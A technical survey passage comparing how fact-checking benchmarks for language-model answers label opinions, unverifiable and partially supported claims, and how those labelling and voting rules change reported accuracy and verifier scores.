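VeriScore's definition requires a claim to have enough detail to identify what it is about. The extraction model has to take that detail from the rest of the answer, and sometimes it isn't there. Metropolitansky and Larson designed Claimify for such cases. They define a fact as something that can be "objectively verified as true or false based on empirical evidence or reality". Unlike VeriScore's, this definition doesn't require a claim to be specific, and Claimify handles vagueness in a separate step.

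Claimify first checks whether a sentence contains anything verifiable. If the sentence mixes facts and opinions, a language model rewrites it to keep only the facts. If nothing verifiable is left, Claimify labels the sentence "No verifiable claims" and stops processing it.

In the next step, the model looks for ambiguity. In "They will update the policy next year", it's unclear who "they" are, which policy they mean and which year "next year" refers to. Grammar can also cause ambiguity. A sentence saying that AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B may mean that it advanced both at each company or one at each. If the surrounding text mentions that Company A builds solar panels and Company B reduces farms' water use, most readers would choose the second reading.

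Claimify treats an ambiguity as resolvable if a group of readers would probably agree on the meaning, given the question and the context. The model then rewrites the sentence to state that meaning. Otherwise, Claimify labels the sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" and drops all of it, including any parts that are clear.

The last step splits the remaining sentences into claims and puts inferred details in brackets. For a question about celebrities' views on the Middle East, "John has called for peace" becomes "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". The brackets show the fact-checker which words were not in the original sentence.

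Dropping ambiguous sentences keeps a model from being marked wrong when its meaning is misread, but it also leaves vague writing unpenalized. If a chatbot writes "it opened around then" instead of "the tram opened in 1998" and the context doesn't clarify the meaning, a possible error disappears from the precision score. A recall term like VeriScore's would partly offset this, because the answer would contain fewer claims.

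Metropolitansky and Larson also propose a way to test whether an extracted claim has lost important context. A model writes a second version of the claim with as much context as possible. A fact-checker then searches for evidence for each version separately and decides whether the evidence supports that version. If only one version is supported, the missing context mattered and the claim fails the test. If neither is supported, the claim passes.

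This last rule can miss cases where removing context turns an unsettled claim into a false one. For example, one short claim says that the podcast guest John Smith supports government regulations, which he opposes elsewhere. The longer version adds the episode and its topic. If the search finds no record of that episode, the evidence supports neither version, so the short claim passes. But the evidence contradicts the short claim, while it neither supports nor contradicts the longer one. With three labels, the test would have separated the contradicted claim from the unsettled one and caught the error.

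### How much gets past the filters

*VeriFastScore* reports a check by its first author of 401 claims that the system had extracted from 21 answers. About 10% were unverifiable, mostly because the answer lacked a name, date or other detail. The system rarely extracted advice or sweeping generalizations. In about 29% of the answers it left out at least one verifiable claim, and in half of those answers it had extracted claims only from the last few sentences.

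VeriFastScore was trained on VeriScore's output, and Rajendhran and colleagues note that both systems sometimes extract unverifiable claims. For example, from an answer about James Joyce's story "Araby", VeriScore extracted the literary interpretation that the chimney symbolizes an unreachable goal and labeled it unsupported.

Removing unverifiable claims could change scores considerably. VeriScore labeled 59% of the claims as supported in the collection that the 21 answers came from. If 10% of the claims were unverifiable and VeriScore had labeled all of them unsupported, removing them would raise the supported share to about 66%. The increase would be smaller if VeriScore had labeled some of them supported.

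VeriScore sometimes extracts and labels text that isn't a claim. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* describes an answer about the singer Mindy Smith from which VeriScore extracted the bare titles of three songs and labeled them supported. In the paper's audit of 300 items that VeriScore had extracted as claims, both annotators judged that 24 (8%) weren't claims. That rate is close to the figure for VeriFastScore, but the researchers chose the sample to include equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims, so the rate among all claims may differ. Extraction is also unstable, because when they ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it returned identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them.

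The instructions may explain part of the difficulty. Rajendhran and colleagues used a language model to find questions likely to produce factual answers, and gave it examples of what to count as a verifiable fact. One example is that Stuyvesant High School is elite. Another, taken from a former pupil's recollections, is that a Catholic school's teaching in 1972 gave no groundwork for science and algebra. Both are closer to opinion or personal experience than to the events and states in VeriScore's definition.

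The audit's annotators confirmed 97% of VeriScore's "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. These figures count "cannot tell from evidence" as unsupported, so VeriScore was marked correct when it rejected a claim that the evidence didn't settle. The other 35% of rejected claims must therefore be ones that both annotators found supported. The published agreement rates imply just under 30 such claims out of about 80 rejected. VeriScore was too strict with these, and a third label for unsettled claims wouldn't have fixed that.

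Because this convention counts an "unsupported" label as correct whether the claim is refuted or unsettled, the 65% doesn't show how many of the claims VeriScore correctly rejected were false.

### What "unsupported" hides

Saeed and Razniewski kept the labels separate. They had OpenAI's gpt-5-mini write roughly a million encyclopedia articles from memory, starting with the engineer Vannevar Bush and continuing with the subjects linked in each article. A second model, gpt-4.1-nano, extracted up to ten claims from each sampled article and compared them with the Wikipedia page on the same subject.

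Of 1,000 randomly chosen articles, 567 had a matching Wikipedia page. In those 567, 68.4% of the claims were true according to Wikipedia, 1.2% were false and 30.5% were unverifiable. With only two labels, about 32% would be labeled unsupported, and a reader might conclude that the model had made up nearly a third of what it wrote. The paper also reports a precision of 97.1%, which excludes unverifiable claims and could give the impression that almost everything is right. By this measure, the answer about the Velmouth tram would score 14 out of 15, or 93%.

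The contrast is clearest when the articles are sorted by distance from the starting point. The next table covers subjects with a Wikipedia page, and its last column adds the two before it.

| Links from Vannevar Bush | Subjects on Wikipedia | True | False | Unverifiable | Unsupported under two labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 92% | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% | 15.5% |
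| 3 | 84% | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% | 19.7% |
| 4 | 67% | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% | 27.4% |
| 5 | 55.5% | 69.0% | 1.2% | 29.8% | 31.0% |
| 6 | 51% | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% | 44.0% |

The model seems to become far less reliable on more obscure subjects when claims get only two labels, but three labels show that nearly all of the change is in claims that Wikipedia neither supports nor contradicts. Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model doesn't make more false claims about obscure subjects, and that the evaluation can't measure its knowledge of them.

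That goes further than the data allow. A checker can refute a claim only with a source that covers the same detail, and such sources are scarce for obscure subjects. If gpt-5-mini invented a minor official's place of birth, a short Wikipedia page would probably neither confirm nor contradict it. The share of refuted claims could therefore stay near 1% even if the model invented much more. Taken at face value, the labels for the random sample show only that between 68% and 99% of the claims are true, depending on how many of the unverifiable ones are true.

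The 1.2% figure is uncertain. A human annotator reviewed 99 of the judge's Wikipedia verdicts, 33 each of supported, refuted and unverifiable, and found 37 claims supported, 24 refuted and 38 unverifiable. At least nine of the 33 "refuted" verdicts were therefore wrong, which suggests that the true rate is even lower. But mistakes in the much larger unverifiable group could easily offset this. If one in 33 of those claims were refuted, the rate would rise from 1.2% to about 2.1%.

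### The case for two labels

Numbers like these are also a reason to merge refuted and unconfirmed claims under one label. If only 12 claims in 1,000 are refuted, each one shifts a verifier's accuracy on refuted claims by about 8 points, and macro-F1 gives this noisy figure as much weight as the figures for the other labels. Refutation also seems to be the hardest verdict for judges to get right. Two labels are simpler for annotators to apply and for small models to learn. For some purposes the distinction makes no difference, as with a newspaper that prints only confirmed statements and would cut both kinds of claim.

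But refuted claims are sometimes more common. They made up 13.1% of the claims in JSFactCheckBench, which used questions about misleading information, and 13 of the 30 unsupported PerplexityAI facts contradicted a Wikipedia sentence. Whether a third label is worth having depends on the questions and sources, and is hard to know before collecting the labels. Researchers who record three labels can still publish a two-label score, and they won't have to annotate the unsupported claims again if they later want to count the refuted ones separately.

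Recent work still often uses two labels. In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to decide when to search for evidence, and tested it on claims with the gold labels "supported" and "unsupported". It beat FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore on both test sets. On VeriFastScore's data, the best version had a macro-F1 of 73.4%, compared with 63% to 65% for the three older systems.

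Besides macro-F1, they report a false support rate, the share of unsupported claims that a verifier labels as supported. They consider this the most serious error because it lets unsupported content pass as fact. Because there are only two gold labels, the rate counts accepting a refuted claim the same as accepting a true claim for which the search found no evidence. If the unsupported claims were divided as they are in *LLMpedia*, 96% of them would have no evidence either way, and the rate would mostly measure how often a verifier accepts such claims.

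This may be unfair to verifiers that answer from memory. Without search, Claude Opus 4.8 had a false support rate of 68.8% on VeriFastScore's data, where VeriScore supplied the gold labels. In some of these cases, the model may have correctly recalled a fact that VeriScore's search missed. On the second test set, which people labeled, its rate was 42.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed a similar drop, from 72.5% to 41.2%, but the much smaller Qwen3-8B stayed at about 89% on both. We would expect this pattern if the stronger models were sometimes right and the labels wrong, though the two test sets differ in other ways that could also explain it.

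## Factcheck-Bench, FavaBench and JSFactCheckBench: labels for opinions and other claims without a truth value

FActScore and SAFE usually treat opinions as unsupported claims, and VeriScore tries to discard them before checking. Either way, the score doesn't show how many opinions an answer contained. Three other benchmarks label opinions explicitly. Factcheck-Bench leaves them in the answer unchecked, FavaBench counts them as hallucinations, and JSFactCheckBench excludes them from scoring.

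### What the labels cover

Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues (2023) split fact-checking into eight steps in *Factcheck-Bench* so that they could test each one separately. In the third step, annotators sort statements into four categories: factual claims, opinions, "not a claim" (questions, exclamations and commands) and "other" (remarks like "As a language model, I cannot..."). They also decide whether each statement is worth checking. A factual claim may not be worth checking if it is as obvious as the sun rising in the east.

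Only claims worth checking go on to the search for evidence and are labeled true, false or not enough evidence. "The tram is the nicest way to see Velmouth" would be an opinion, so nobody would look for evidence. In the last step, annotators put the answer back together from the true claims, the corrected claims and the statements that weren't worth checking, so the opinion about the tram would stay in the corrected answer.

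*Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (Mishra, Asai and colleagues, 2024) defines hallucinations broadly enough to include opinions. Its benchmark, FavaBench, has six types of hallucination. Four are ordinary errors, such as a wrong name or an invented event. The fifth, "subjective", is for expressions that "lack universal validity", such as "Lionel Messi is the best soccer player in the world". The sixth, "unverifiable", is for statements of fact that no retrieved web page supports or contradicts, such as the claim that Messi enjoys singing for his family in his free time. The researchers recommend removing text of the last two types from the answer.

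JSFactCheckBench uses the label "unevaluable" for claims that look like assertions but that nobody could verify even in principle. Niwa and colleagues include hypothetical conditionals, value judgments ("The government should be more transparent"), a chatbot's remarks about itself ("I cannot provide detailed information") and evaluations with no stated standard, such as the claim that Japan allocates a large budget to scholarships for international students. If that claim gives the amount, 22.2 billion yen, annotators check it like any other.

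The three benchmarks also use different labels for facts that only a few people know. FavaBench counts a claim about Messi's singing as an error. The JSFactCheckBench guidelines label a similar claim, that Ohtani was born at 21:03 on July 5, 1994, as NEI because it states a fact, and the benchmark scores verifiers on it. Under the Factcheck-Bench guidelines, personal experiences are uncheckable, although Wang and colleagues also mention private details among the 30 claims they left undetermined for lack of evidence.

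The boundary of the opinion label is uncertain even within one benchmark. One annotated answer in FavaBench includes the claim that people generally regard JetBlue as the most luxurious airline flying within the continental United States. The annotators marked this as subjective, but a survey of travelers could check it. They left "ample legroom" in the next sentence unmarked, although "ample" has no stated standard and JSFactCheckBench's annotators might have called a claim based on it unevaluable.

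### Counts and agreement

| Benchmark | Opinions and similar text | Annotator agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Factcheck-Bench | 16 opinions and 1 non-claim among 678 claims (2.5%) | No rate reported; pairs discussed each case until they agreed |
| FavaBench | Subjective text is 5.8% to 9.9% of marked errors in one table, 20.2% in another | 75.1% on whether a sentence contains an error, 60.3% on the exact type |
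| JSFactCheckBench | 175 unevaluable claims among 1,913 (9.1%) | 94% in a recheck of 50 claims |

Factcheck-Bench has few opinions because Wang and colleagues selected answers that were full of factual claims and likely to be wrong. They started with 45 known or suspected failures of chatbots and added ChatGPT answers with a FActScore below 0.2. They later removed 16 answers to questions without a standard correct answer, including six non-factual questions. The 2.5% is therefore a poor estimate of how often chatbots give opinions.

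FavaBench's figures are harder to interpret because the paper contradicts itself. In one table, subjective and unverifiable text together make up 19.5% of the errors in ChatGPT's output, 14.9% for the smaller of two Llama 2 models and 12.1% for the larger one. A table in the appendix puts the same two types at 60.5% of all errors, which is too high to be a weighted average of those three figures. The main text matches the first table in one place, where it gives the share of entity errors as 48.3%, but the introduction seems to follow the appendix table.

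This affects the headline result that 59.8% of ChatGPT's answers contained at least one hallucination. An answer with a single opinion and no factual mistakes counts toward that percentage. If most of the errors are opinions or unverifiable remarks, the share of answers with a factual mistake could be much lower.

The agreement figures also suggest that FavaBench's error types are hard to tell apart. Two students annotated each answer after 45 minutes of training, and they agreed much less often about the type of error than about whether a sentence had one. The paper introduces both figures as Cohen's kappa but reports them as percentages, so it's unclear whether they correct for chance agreement.

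### How well detectors find opinions

An automated pipeline can use an opinion label only if a model can apply it. Wang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to sort their 678 claims into the four categories. It classified 93.2% of them correctly, but calling every claim factual would have been right for 97.5%. ChatGPT often mistook opinions for factual claims. The published accuracy and average recall imply that it recognized only about 3 of the 16 opinions.

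ChatGPT's macro-F1 was also slightly lower than the constant answer's (0.319 vs. 0.329), but the two averages seem to cover different numbers of labels. ChatGPT sometimes chose "other", which isn't the gold label of any claim in the set. Standard scoring software then counts "other" in ChatGPT's average as a fourth label with an F1 of zero, while it averages the constant answer over three labels. Over those three labels, ChatGPT would score about 0.43.

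Mishra and colleagues used FavaBench to compare ChatGPT and GPT-4 with FAVA, a small Llama 2 model they had trained on text with deliberately inserted errors. FAVA and one version of ChatGPT also received five retrieved documents. The table shows F1 scores, out of 100, for detecting whether a sentence contains each type of text.

| Detector | Subjective, in ChatGPT's answers | Unverifiable, in ChatGPT's answers | Subjective, in Llama 2 70B's answers | Unverifiable, in Llama 2 70B's answers |
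|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 7.7 | 0.0 | 17.6 | 12.8 |
| ChatGPT with documents | 37.7 | 15.5 | 17.8 | 4.7 |
| GPT-4 | 50.0 | 17.2 | 2.0 | 25.0 |
| FAVA | 70.5 | 35.3 | 31.3 | 43.4 |

FAVA's 31.3 for subjective text is probably a mistake. The paper also reports 70.6% precision and 63.7% recall on the same answers, which give an F1 of about 67. The 31.3 matches FAVA's score on answers from the smaller Llama 2 model, so somebody may have copied it into the wrong table.

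With that correction, FAVA is much better at finding subjective text than unverifiable text. This makes sense because the wording of a sentence often shows that it is an opinion, whereas a detector can call a factual statement unverifiable only after establishing that no page confirms or refutes it. Mishra and colleagues point out that five documents are often too few to establish this.

These detectors are old, and *FRED* (2025) reports a higher F1 of 90.3 for unverifiable text on FAVA data, using a fine-tuned version of Microsoft's small model Phi-4. Part of the improvement could come from easier test material. Besides the human-annotated answers, the FAVA project produced about 35,000 training passages with inserted errors, and an unverifiable sentence that a model wrote on request is probably easier to spot than one in an ordinary answer. The two results are comparable only if both come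 from the annotated answers.

*OpenFactCheck* (2024) reuses Factcheck-Bench to compare complete fact-checking systems, but scores them only on how well they identify true and false claims, so recognizing opinions correctly may not improve a system's score.

### How JSFactCheckBench's voting rules move the counts

JSFactCheckBench contains 929 supported, 250 refuted, 559 NEI and 175 unevaluable claims. These counts depend on two voting rules. Votes for "unevaluable" count only if they are unanimous, and decisive evidence overrides NEI. The table compares these rules with a simple majority.

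| Votes | Gold label | Label by simple majority |
|---|---|---|
| Unevaluable, unevaluable, unevaluable | Unevaluable | Unevaluable |
| Unevaluable, unevaluable, NEI | NEI | Unevaluable |
| Unevaluable, unevaluable, supported | Supported | Unevaluable |
| Supported, NEI, NEI | Supported | NEI |

The unanimity rule makes the unevaluable class smaller and the other three larger. The paper doesn't publish the individual votes, so the size of the effect is unknown, but it could be substantial. If each annotator recognized an unevaluable claim 90% of the time, independently of the others, all three would recognize about 73% of such claims, while at least two would recognize about 97%. There would then be about 240 unevaluable claims, of which 175 were labeled unevaluable and about 65 were given other labels.

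The second rule moves claims from NEI to "supported" and "refuted". This is reasonable because an annotator who finds decisive evidence normally has to quote it, and the other two may have missed the passage among up to ten pages. But the rule also magnifies mistakes. If each annotator wrongly sees decisive evidence for 5% of the unsettled claims, again independently, about 14% of those claims will end up as supported or refuted, compared with less than 1% under a majority vote.

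Niwa and colleagues report that the rules settled 98% of the factuality labels without discussion. This isn't an agreement rate, because the rules also settle a claim that one annotator called supported, another NEI and the third unevaluable. In the recheck, two new annotators labeled 50 claims using the passage from the original judgment, and both matched the gold label on 94%. The guidelines called for no evidence link for NEI and unevaluable claims, so the recheck is probably a better test of the other two labels.

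A language model extracted the benchmark's claims from the answers in five steps, the last of which was to check each claim and revise it so that it could be verified objectively. The paper doesn't explain why 175 unevaluable claims remained, but revising a claim can only help if the missing information exists. If the answer never mentions an amount, the model can't turn "a large budget" into a checkable figure without making one up. "The government should be more transparent" is a value judgment however it is worded.

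The procedure as described also has no step for discarding claims, unlike VeriScore's. A small model, Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, carried out every step. It may have created some unevaluable claims itself by separating an evaluation from the figure that explained it, for example when splitting a sentence about a large budget of 22.2 billion yen.

### The denominator and the verifiers' scores

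The share of supported claims depends on which other labels are in the denominator. It is 78.8% (929 out of 1,179) if only supported and refuted claims count, 53.5% if NEI claims are added, and 48.6% if unevaluable claims are added too. The annotators also recorded how each claim relates to the question, which makes it possible to calculate the shares separately for each type of relation.

| Claims | Supported and refuted only | With NEI | With NEI and unevaluable |
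|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,913 | 78.8% | 53.5% | 48.6% |
| Direct answers (483) | 78.1% | 54.3% | 51.8% |
| Related information (1,250) | 78.4% | 54.7% | 50.0% |
| Irrelevant to the question (180) | 87.1% | 39.7% | 30.0% |

Irrelevant claims have the highest supported share with the first denominator and the lowest with the other two. Only 62 of them are supported or refuted, so the 87.1% is rough, but the drop to 30.0% is too large to be noise.

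The voting rules also affect these shares. If the 65 hypothetical missing claims were all labeled NEI, moving them to the unevaluable class would raise the middle figure for all claims from 53.5% to 55.5%.

These percentages describe answers written by eleven language models. To test verifiers, Niwa and colleagues removed the unevaluable claims and asked six models to label the remaining 1,738 as supported, refuted or NEI. The next table gives each model's macro-F1 when it received the passage that decided the label. The last column gives the score when the model also received the date, the question and the full answer that the claim came from.

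| Verifier | Claim and passage | With date, question and full answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.770 | 0.714 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.753 | 0.750 |
| LLM-jp-4 | 0.752 | 0.370 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Ja | 0.724 | 0.334 |
| Qwen3-Swallow | 0.695 | 0.352 |
| Llama-3.1-Swallow | 0.691 | 0.350 |

The four smaller models do far worse when they are given the full answer. LLM-jp-4 labeled 54% of the claims as supported when it wasn't given the answer and 93% when it was, although the prompt included a warning that the answer might be wrong. Labeling every claim as supported would give a macro-F1 of about 0.23.

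The scores in the first column could be too high. The paper doesn't specify what passage the verifiers received for the 559 NEI claims, for which no passage was decisive. If that part of the prompt was empty or looked different, it could have revealed the label.

This test didn't require the verifiers to recognize opinions, but a fact-checker given the same extracted claims in practice would have to. GPT-5.1 labeled 74.1% of the 1,738 claims correctly when it was given the text of the cited web page instead of the short passage. If it had to label all 1,913 claims without an "unevaluable" option, it would get the other 175 wrong and its accuracy would fall to 67.3%. If it had that option, recognized 90% of the 175 and made no new mistakes on the rest, its accuracy would rise to 75.6%. The benchmark doesn't show which figure is closer to the accuracy GPT-5.1 would actually have on all 1,913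 claims.

### Is an opinion in a factual answer an error?

The best reason to count opinions as errors is that readers may mistake them for facts, since chatbots tend to state both in the same confident tone. A claim that an airline is the most luxurious could mislead someone choosing a flight as easily as a wrong price could, and they have no way to check the claim. Deleting such a sentence from an encyclopedia article is usually right.

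But users sometimes ask for an evaluation. FavaBench's annotated answer about JetBlue reads like a reply to someone who asked which airline was the most luxurious. Deleting the subjective sentence would remove the reply and leave a description of seats and blankets. Counting that sentence as a hallucination also puts it in the same category as an invented cricket ground, another FavaBench example, although the two need different fixes.

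One can instead treat opinions as harmless because they contain nothing to correct. A fact-checker that deletes them is editing the answer for reasons unrelated to factual accuracy. Wang and colleagues instruct annotators to preserve the original intent and style and to change as little as possible, which implies keeping opinions. This argument is convincing for a remark about a pleasant tram ride, but less so for "this treatment is well worth the risk", which could hurt someone whether or not it has a truth value.

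The argument for excluding opinions from the score is that a factuality benchmark is meant to measure how accurate a model is about facts. Suppose two chatbots each get 90% of their factual claims right, but one makes only factual claims, while a fifth of the other's claims are opinions. If opinions count as errors, the first scores 90% and the second 72%, even though they are equally reliable about facts. If opinions are excluded, both score 90%.

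However, excluding claims leaves vague writing unpenalized, as does Claimify's removal of ambiguous sentences. A benchmark can limit this problem by publishing the number of excluded claims, as JSFactCheckBench does, so that readers can identify an unusually vague model.

Of the 175 unevaluable claims in JSFactCheckBench, 108 are related information, 44 are irrelevant and 23 directly answer the question. These labels don't support excluding opinions on the grounds that they are mostly asides that don't matter to the person asking. Irrelevant claims are more often unevaluable (24.4%) than related information (8.6%) or direct answers (4.8%), but there are far fewer of them. Some of the 23 direct answers may be refusals rather than opinions, since "I do not know" counts as a direct answer under the guidelines.

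Exclusion seems the best of the three approaches for comparing verifiers, provided that the benchmark separately tests whether a verifier can recognize an opinion. Otherwise, the treatment of opinions can determine which verifier scores higher. A verifier that declines to judge opinions would miss errors in FavaBench, get credit in Factcheck-Bench's sorting step and go untested on opinions in JSFactCheckBench.

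### Peer reviews and the grounds for an opinion

Another option is to label opinions by their grounds, as *Peerify* does. A language model tagged 444 of its 800 peer-review claims as factual and 356 as subjective. Two other models labeled both kinds using the same four support labels, and a person decided when they disagreed, which happened for 41.4% of the factual claims and 38.2% of the subjective ones. That difference is small enough to be chance, but the paper explains it by saying that a factual claim can depend on one detail in a long manuscript, while vague claims lead both models to choose "partially supported" or "not determined".

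The labels based on the authors' replies to the reviewer match those based on the manuscript on only 175 of the 800 claims, or 21.9%. Given how often each set uses each label, 20.4% would match by chance, so Cohen's kappa is only about 0.02. Of the 175 matching claims, 131 appear to be factual and 44 subjective. If so, the two sets would agree on about 30% of the factual claims but only 12% of the subjective ones.

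The automated labels that had 90% agreement with human labels presumably come from the set based on the authors' replies. The paper attributes them to the manuscript-based set, but 117 of the 300 are "partially supported", and that set has only 93 such labels among all 800 claims. If they do come from the reply-based set, the agreement shows that models and people read the replies in the same way, but it is little evidence that they would agree on what the manuscript supports.

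*Peerify* shows a difficulty with labeling opinions by their grounds. A reviewer's complaint that a method isn't novel might be labeled "supported" because the manuscript's authors conceded the point, or "not determined" because the manuscript doesn't discuss earlier work. Annotators would first have to agree on what counts as grounds, and a chatbot's opinion about a tram or an airline has no manuscript or author reply to check it against. *Peerify* can't settle whether an opinion in a factual answer is an error, because journals and conferences ask reviewers for their opinions.

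## WiCE and LLM-AggreFact: partial support counted as no support

WiCE, a dataset of sentences from Wikipedia, has a separate label for partially supported claims. LLM-AggreFact, which combines WiCE with other datasets, counts these claims as unsupported.

### How WiCE labels a claim in parts

*WiCE* (Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared Wikipedia sentences with the web pages they cite. GPT-3.5 split each sentence into two to six subclaims, and crowd workers checked each subclaim against the cited pages. When a subclaim wasn't fully supported, workers highlighted the words that lacked support. The subclaim was labeled "not supported" if every word was highlighted and "partially supported" if only some were.

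Kamoi and colleagues derived the label for each whole claim from the labels workers gave its subclaims. A claim is supported if all its subclaims are labeled supported, not supported if all are labeled not supported, and partially supported otherwise. Partial support therefore ranges from a claim with six subclaims and one doubtful word to a claim with only one supported detail.

| Development set | Supported | Partially supported | Not supported |
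|---|---|---|---|
| Subclaims | 55.8% | 18.2% | 25.9% |
| Whole claims | 33.0% | 54.7% | 12.3% |

Most subclaims are supported, but most claims are only partially supported, because one flawed subclaim is enough to change a claim's label. These shares don't describe Wikipedia as a whole, because WiCE left out sentences that GPT-3.5 couldn't split and used a fairly weak model to remove sentences whose subclaims all looked supported. The second filter removed 45% of the remaining development claims.

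WiCE also excludes some claims on which the workers disagreed. Five workers judged each subclaim in the development and test sets, and the majority label was used. If there was no majority and the votes were split evenly between "partially supported" and "not supported", the subclaim was labeled "partially supported". The researchers considered any other subclaim without a majority too subjective and dropped the whole claim, which removed 12.5% of the development claims.

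### Scores on WiCE

Kamoi and colleagues trained models on all three labels but scored them on only two, "supported" and everything else. The paper therefore doesn't show how well a model distinguishes partial support from none. With two labels, 67.0% of the development claims count as unsupported, although about four fifths of those are partially supported.

The paper's "majority label" baseline is misleading for whole claims. Its 33.0% accuracy is what a verifier would get by always answering "supported", which is the most common label for subclaims but not for claims. Always answering "not supported" would be right about two thirds of the time, more often than seven of the nine models tested without training on WiCE. With three labels, the best constant answer would be "partially supported", with an accuracy of 54.7%.

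The next table shows two-label accuracy. T5-3B is a language model with three billion parameters. In the rows marked "relevant sentences", the model received the sentences the crowd workers had selected as evidence and was tested on 100 claims and 100 subclaims.

| Verifier | Evidence | Claims | Subclaims |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-3B, not trained on WiCE | Cited pages | 75.1% | 79.6% |
| T5-3B, trained on WiCE | Cited pages | 79.1% | 85.0% |
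| T5-3B, trained on WiCE | Relevant sentences | 88.0% | 89.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Relevant sentences | 32.0% | 73.3% |
| GPT-4 | Relevant sentences | 77.0% | 92.0% |
| Humans (50 claims) | Cited pages | 92.0% | 94.4% |

GPT-4 was better than the trained T5-3B on subclaims but 11 points worse on whole claims. GPT-3.5's accuracy on whole claims was lower than always answering "supported" would usually get. Its accuracy and F1 score imply that it correctly rejected only 10 claims, although at least 67 of the 100 lacked full support. It seems to have accepted nearly every partially supported claim. The prompt offered "partially supported" as an answer, so the model could have indicated that some support was missing without rejecting the claim outright.

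These models are old, and newer ones would probably do better. But the gap between claims and subclaims shows why partial support is difficult. A verifier has to notice one unsupported detail in a sentence that otherwise matches the evidence.

One remedy is to have the verifier score each subclaim and then combine the scores. Kamoi and colleagues used the harmonic mean because they found the minimum too sensitive to mistakes. Taking the minimum mirrors the rule behind the gold labels, but a single wrongly rejected subclaim then causes the whole claim to be rejected. Low scores also pull down the harmonic mean, but less drastically. A softer rule can therefore suit an imperfect verifier better, even when the gold labels follow a strict one.

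### How LLM-AggreFact reduces everything to two labels

*MiniCheck* (2024) introduced LLM-AggreFact along with a family of small fact-checking models. The benchmark originally combined ten datasets, and a later version added an eleventh, RAGTruth. Each item pairs a document with a claim, which is usually a sentence but in one dataset is a whole news summary.

Some of the datasets already had two labels and kept them. In the others, only the label for full support became "supported", and all other labels became "unsupported". The table shows five examples. ClaimVerify contains cited sentences from four generative search engines, ExpertQA contains answers to questions written by specialists in 32 fields, and REVEAL contains reasoning steps from language models.

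| Dataset | Original labels | Becomes "supported" | Unsupported share of test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE | Supported, partially supported, not supported | Supported | 69% |
| ExpertQA | Complete, partial or incomplete support | Complete | 20% |
| ClaimVerify | Fully supported or not | Fully supported | 27% |
| Factcheck-Bench | Complete support, partial support, refuted, irrelevant | Complete support | 76% |
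| REVEAL | Fully attributable, partially attributable, contradictory | Fully attributable | 77% |

"Unsupported" therefore means something different in each dataset. In WiCE it mostly means partial support, while in Factcheck-Bench it also covers claims paired with irrelevant documents. LLM-AggreFact has about 3,100 items from Factcheck-Bench's 678 claims, so the same claim can appear with several documents. Even a true claim is "unsupported" when the document is about something else, and these claims are usually easy to reject.

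The merge matters most for WiCE. Suppose a verifier recognizes every supported claim and every claim with no support, but accepts all partially supported ones. Given the label proportions in the development set, it would correctly classify only 18% of the claims labeled unsupported in LLM-AggreFact, and its balanced accuracy would be 59%. If partial support counted as positive, the same answers would score 100%. The forced-choice problem described earlier is more extreme here because more than half of the claims are partially supported.

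There is a good argument for counting partial support as no support, because a reader who relies on a sentence relies on all of it. A wrong dose can do harm even if the date beside it is correct. Using two labels also lets researchers compare verifiers across datasets that drew the boundaries of partial support differently. But it treats a sentence with one unsupported detail the same as a complete invention. Kamoi and colleagues believe that many of the unsupported claims in WiCE are true and that the cited page just doesn't establish them. Graded scales, such as the one from TREC 2024, keep partly supported sentences separate from wholly unsupported ones.

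*MiniCheck* also built the strict rule into its training data. GPT-4 wrote documents in which each fact in a claim could be established only by combining two sentences. It then wrote versions without one of those sentences, which left one fact without support, so the whole claim was labeled "unsupported". The best MiniCheck model learned from about 14,000 synthetic examples like these and 21,000 from an older dataset. Its average balanced accuracy was 74.7%, close to GPT-4's 75.3%, at less than a four-hundredth of the cost. Without the synthetic examples, its accuracy fell to 59.9%.

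In another experiment, a verifier checked each fact in a claim separately and accepted the claim only if it accepted every fact. This made little difference on average. GPT-4's average score rose by 0.3 points, and that of MiniCheck's best model fell by 1.4. On WiCE, GPT-4 dropped from 80.4% to 77.6%, even though WiCE's gold labels come from this kind of rule. Errors on individual facts may explain the drop. If a verifier correctly accepts a supported fact 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will accept only 86% of supported claims that contain three facts.

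### Do human labels follow the strict rule?

WiCE's claim labels follow the strict rule because a formula produces them. In many other datasets, annotators gave one label to a whole sentence or summary, and it is unclear whether they rejected it for a single unsupported part. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that annotators often accept a summary if most of it is right, and tested this on four sets of summaries.

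The conversion to two labels varies between the source datasets. For SummEval, annotators rated each summary's consistency from 1 to 5, and a summary counts as faithful only if all of them gave it a 5. For FRANK, a summary counts as faithful if most annotators found no factual error. For CLIFF, any marked error makes the summary unfaithful.

The researchers had five open-weight language models judge each sentence of a summary as faithful (1) or unfaithful (0). They combined each model's judgments by taking either the minimum or the mean. The minimum implements the strict rule, since a single 0 makes the result 0. The mean gives partial credit, so a summary with judgments of 1, 1 and 0 gets 0.67. If annotators follow the strict rule and the models judge sentences accurately, the human labels should correlate more strongly with the minimum than with the mean.

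With perfect judges and strict annotators, the correlation with the minimum would be exactly 1. For summaries of n sentences that are each faithful with probability p, independently of one another, the correlation r with the mean would satisfy

r² = n·pⁿ⁻¹ / (1 + p + … + pⁿ⁻¹).

For three sentences and p = 0.8, r is about 0.89. The difference between the two correlations is small even in this ideal case, and judges' mistakes can reverse it. One false alarm changes the minimum from 1 to 0 but lowers the mean of three judgments by only a third. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculated how many errors their test could tolerate and compared this with the judges' error rates on 100 summaries they had labeled by hand.

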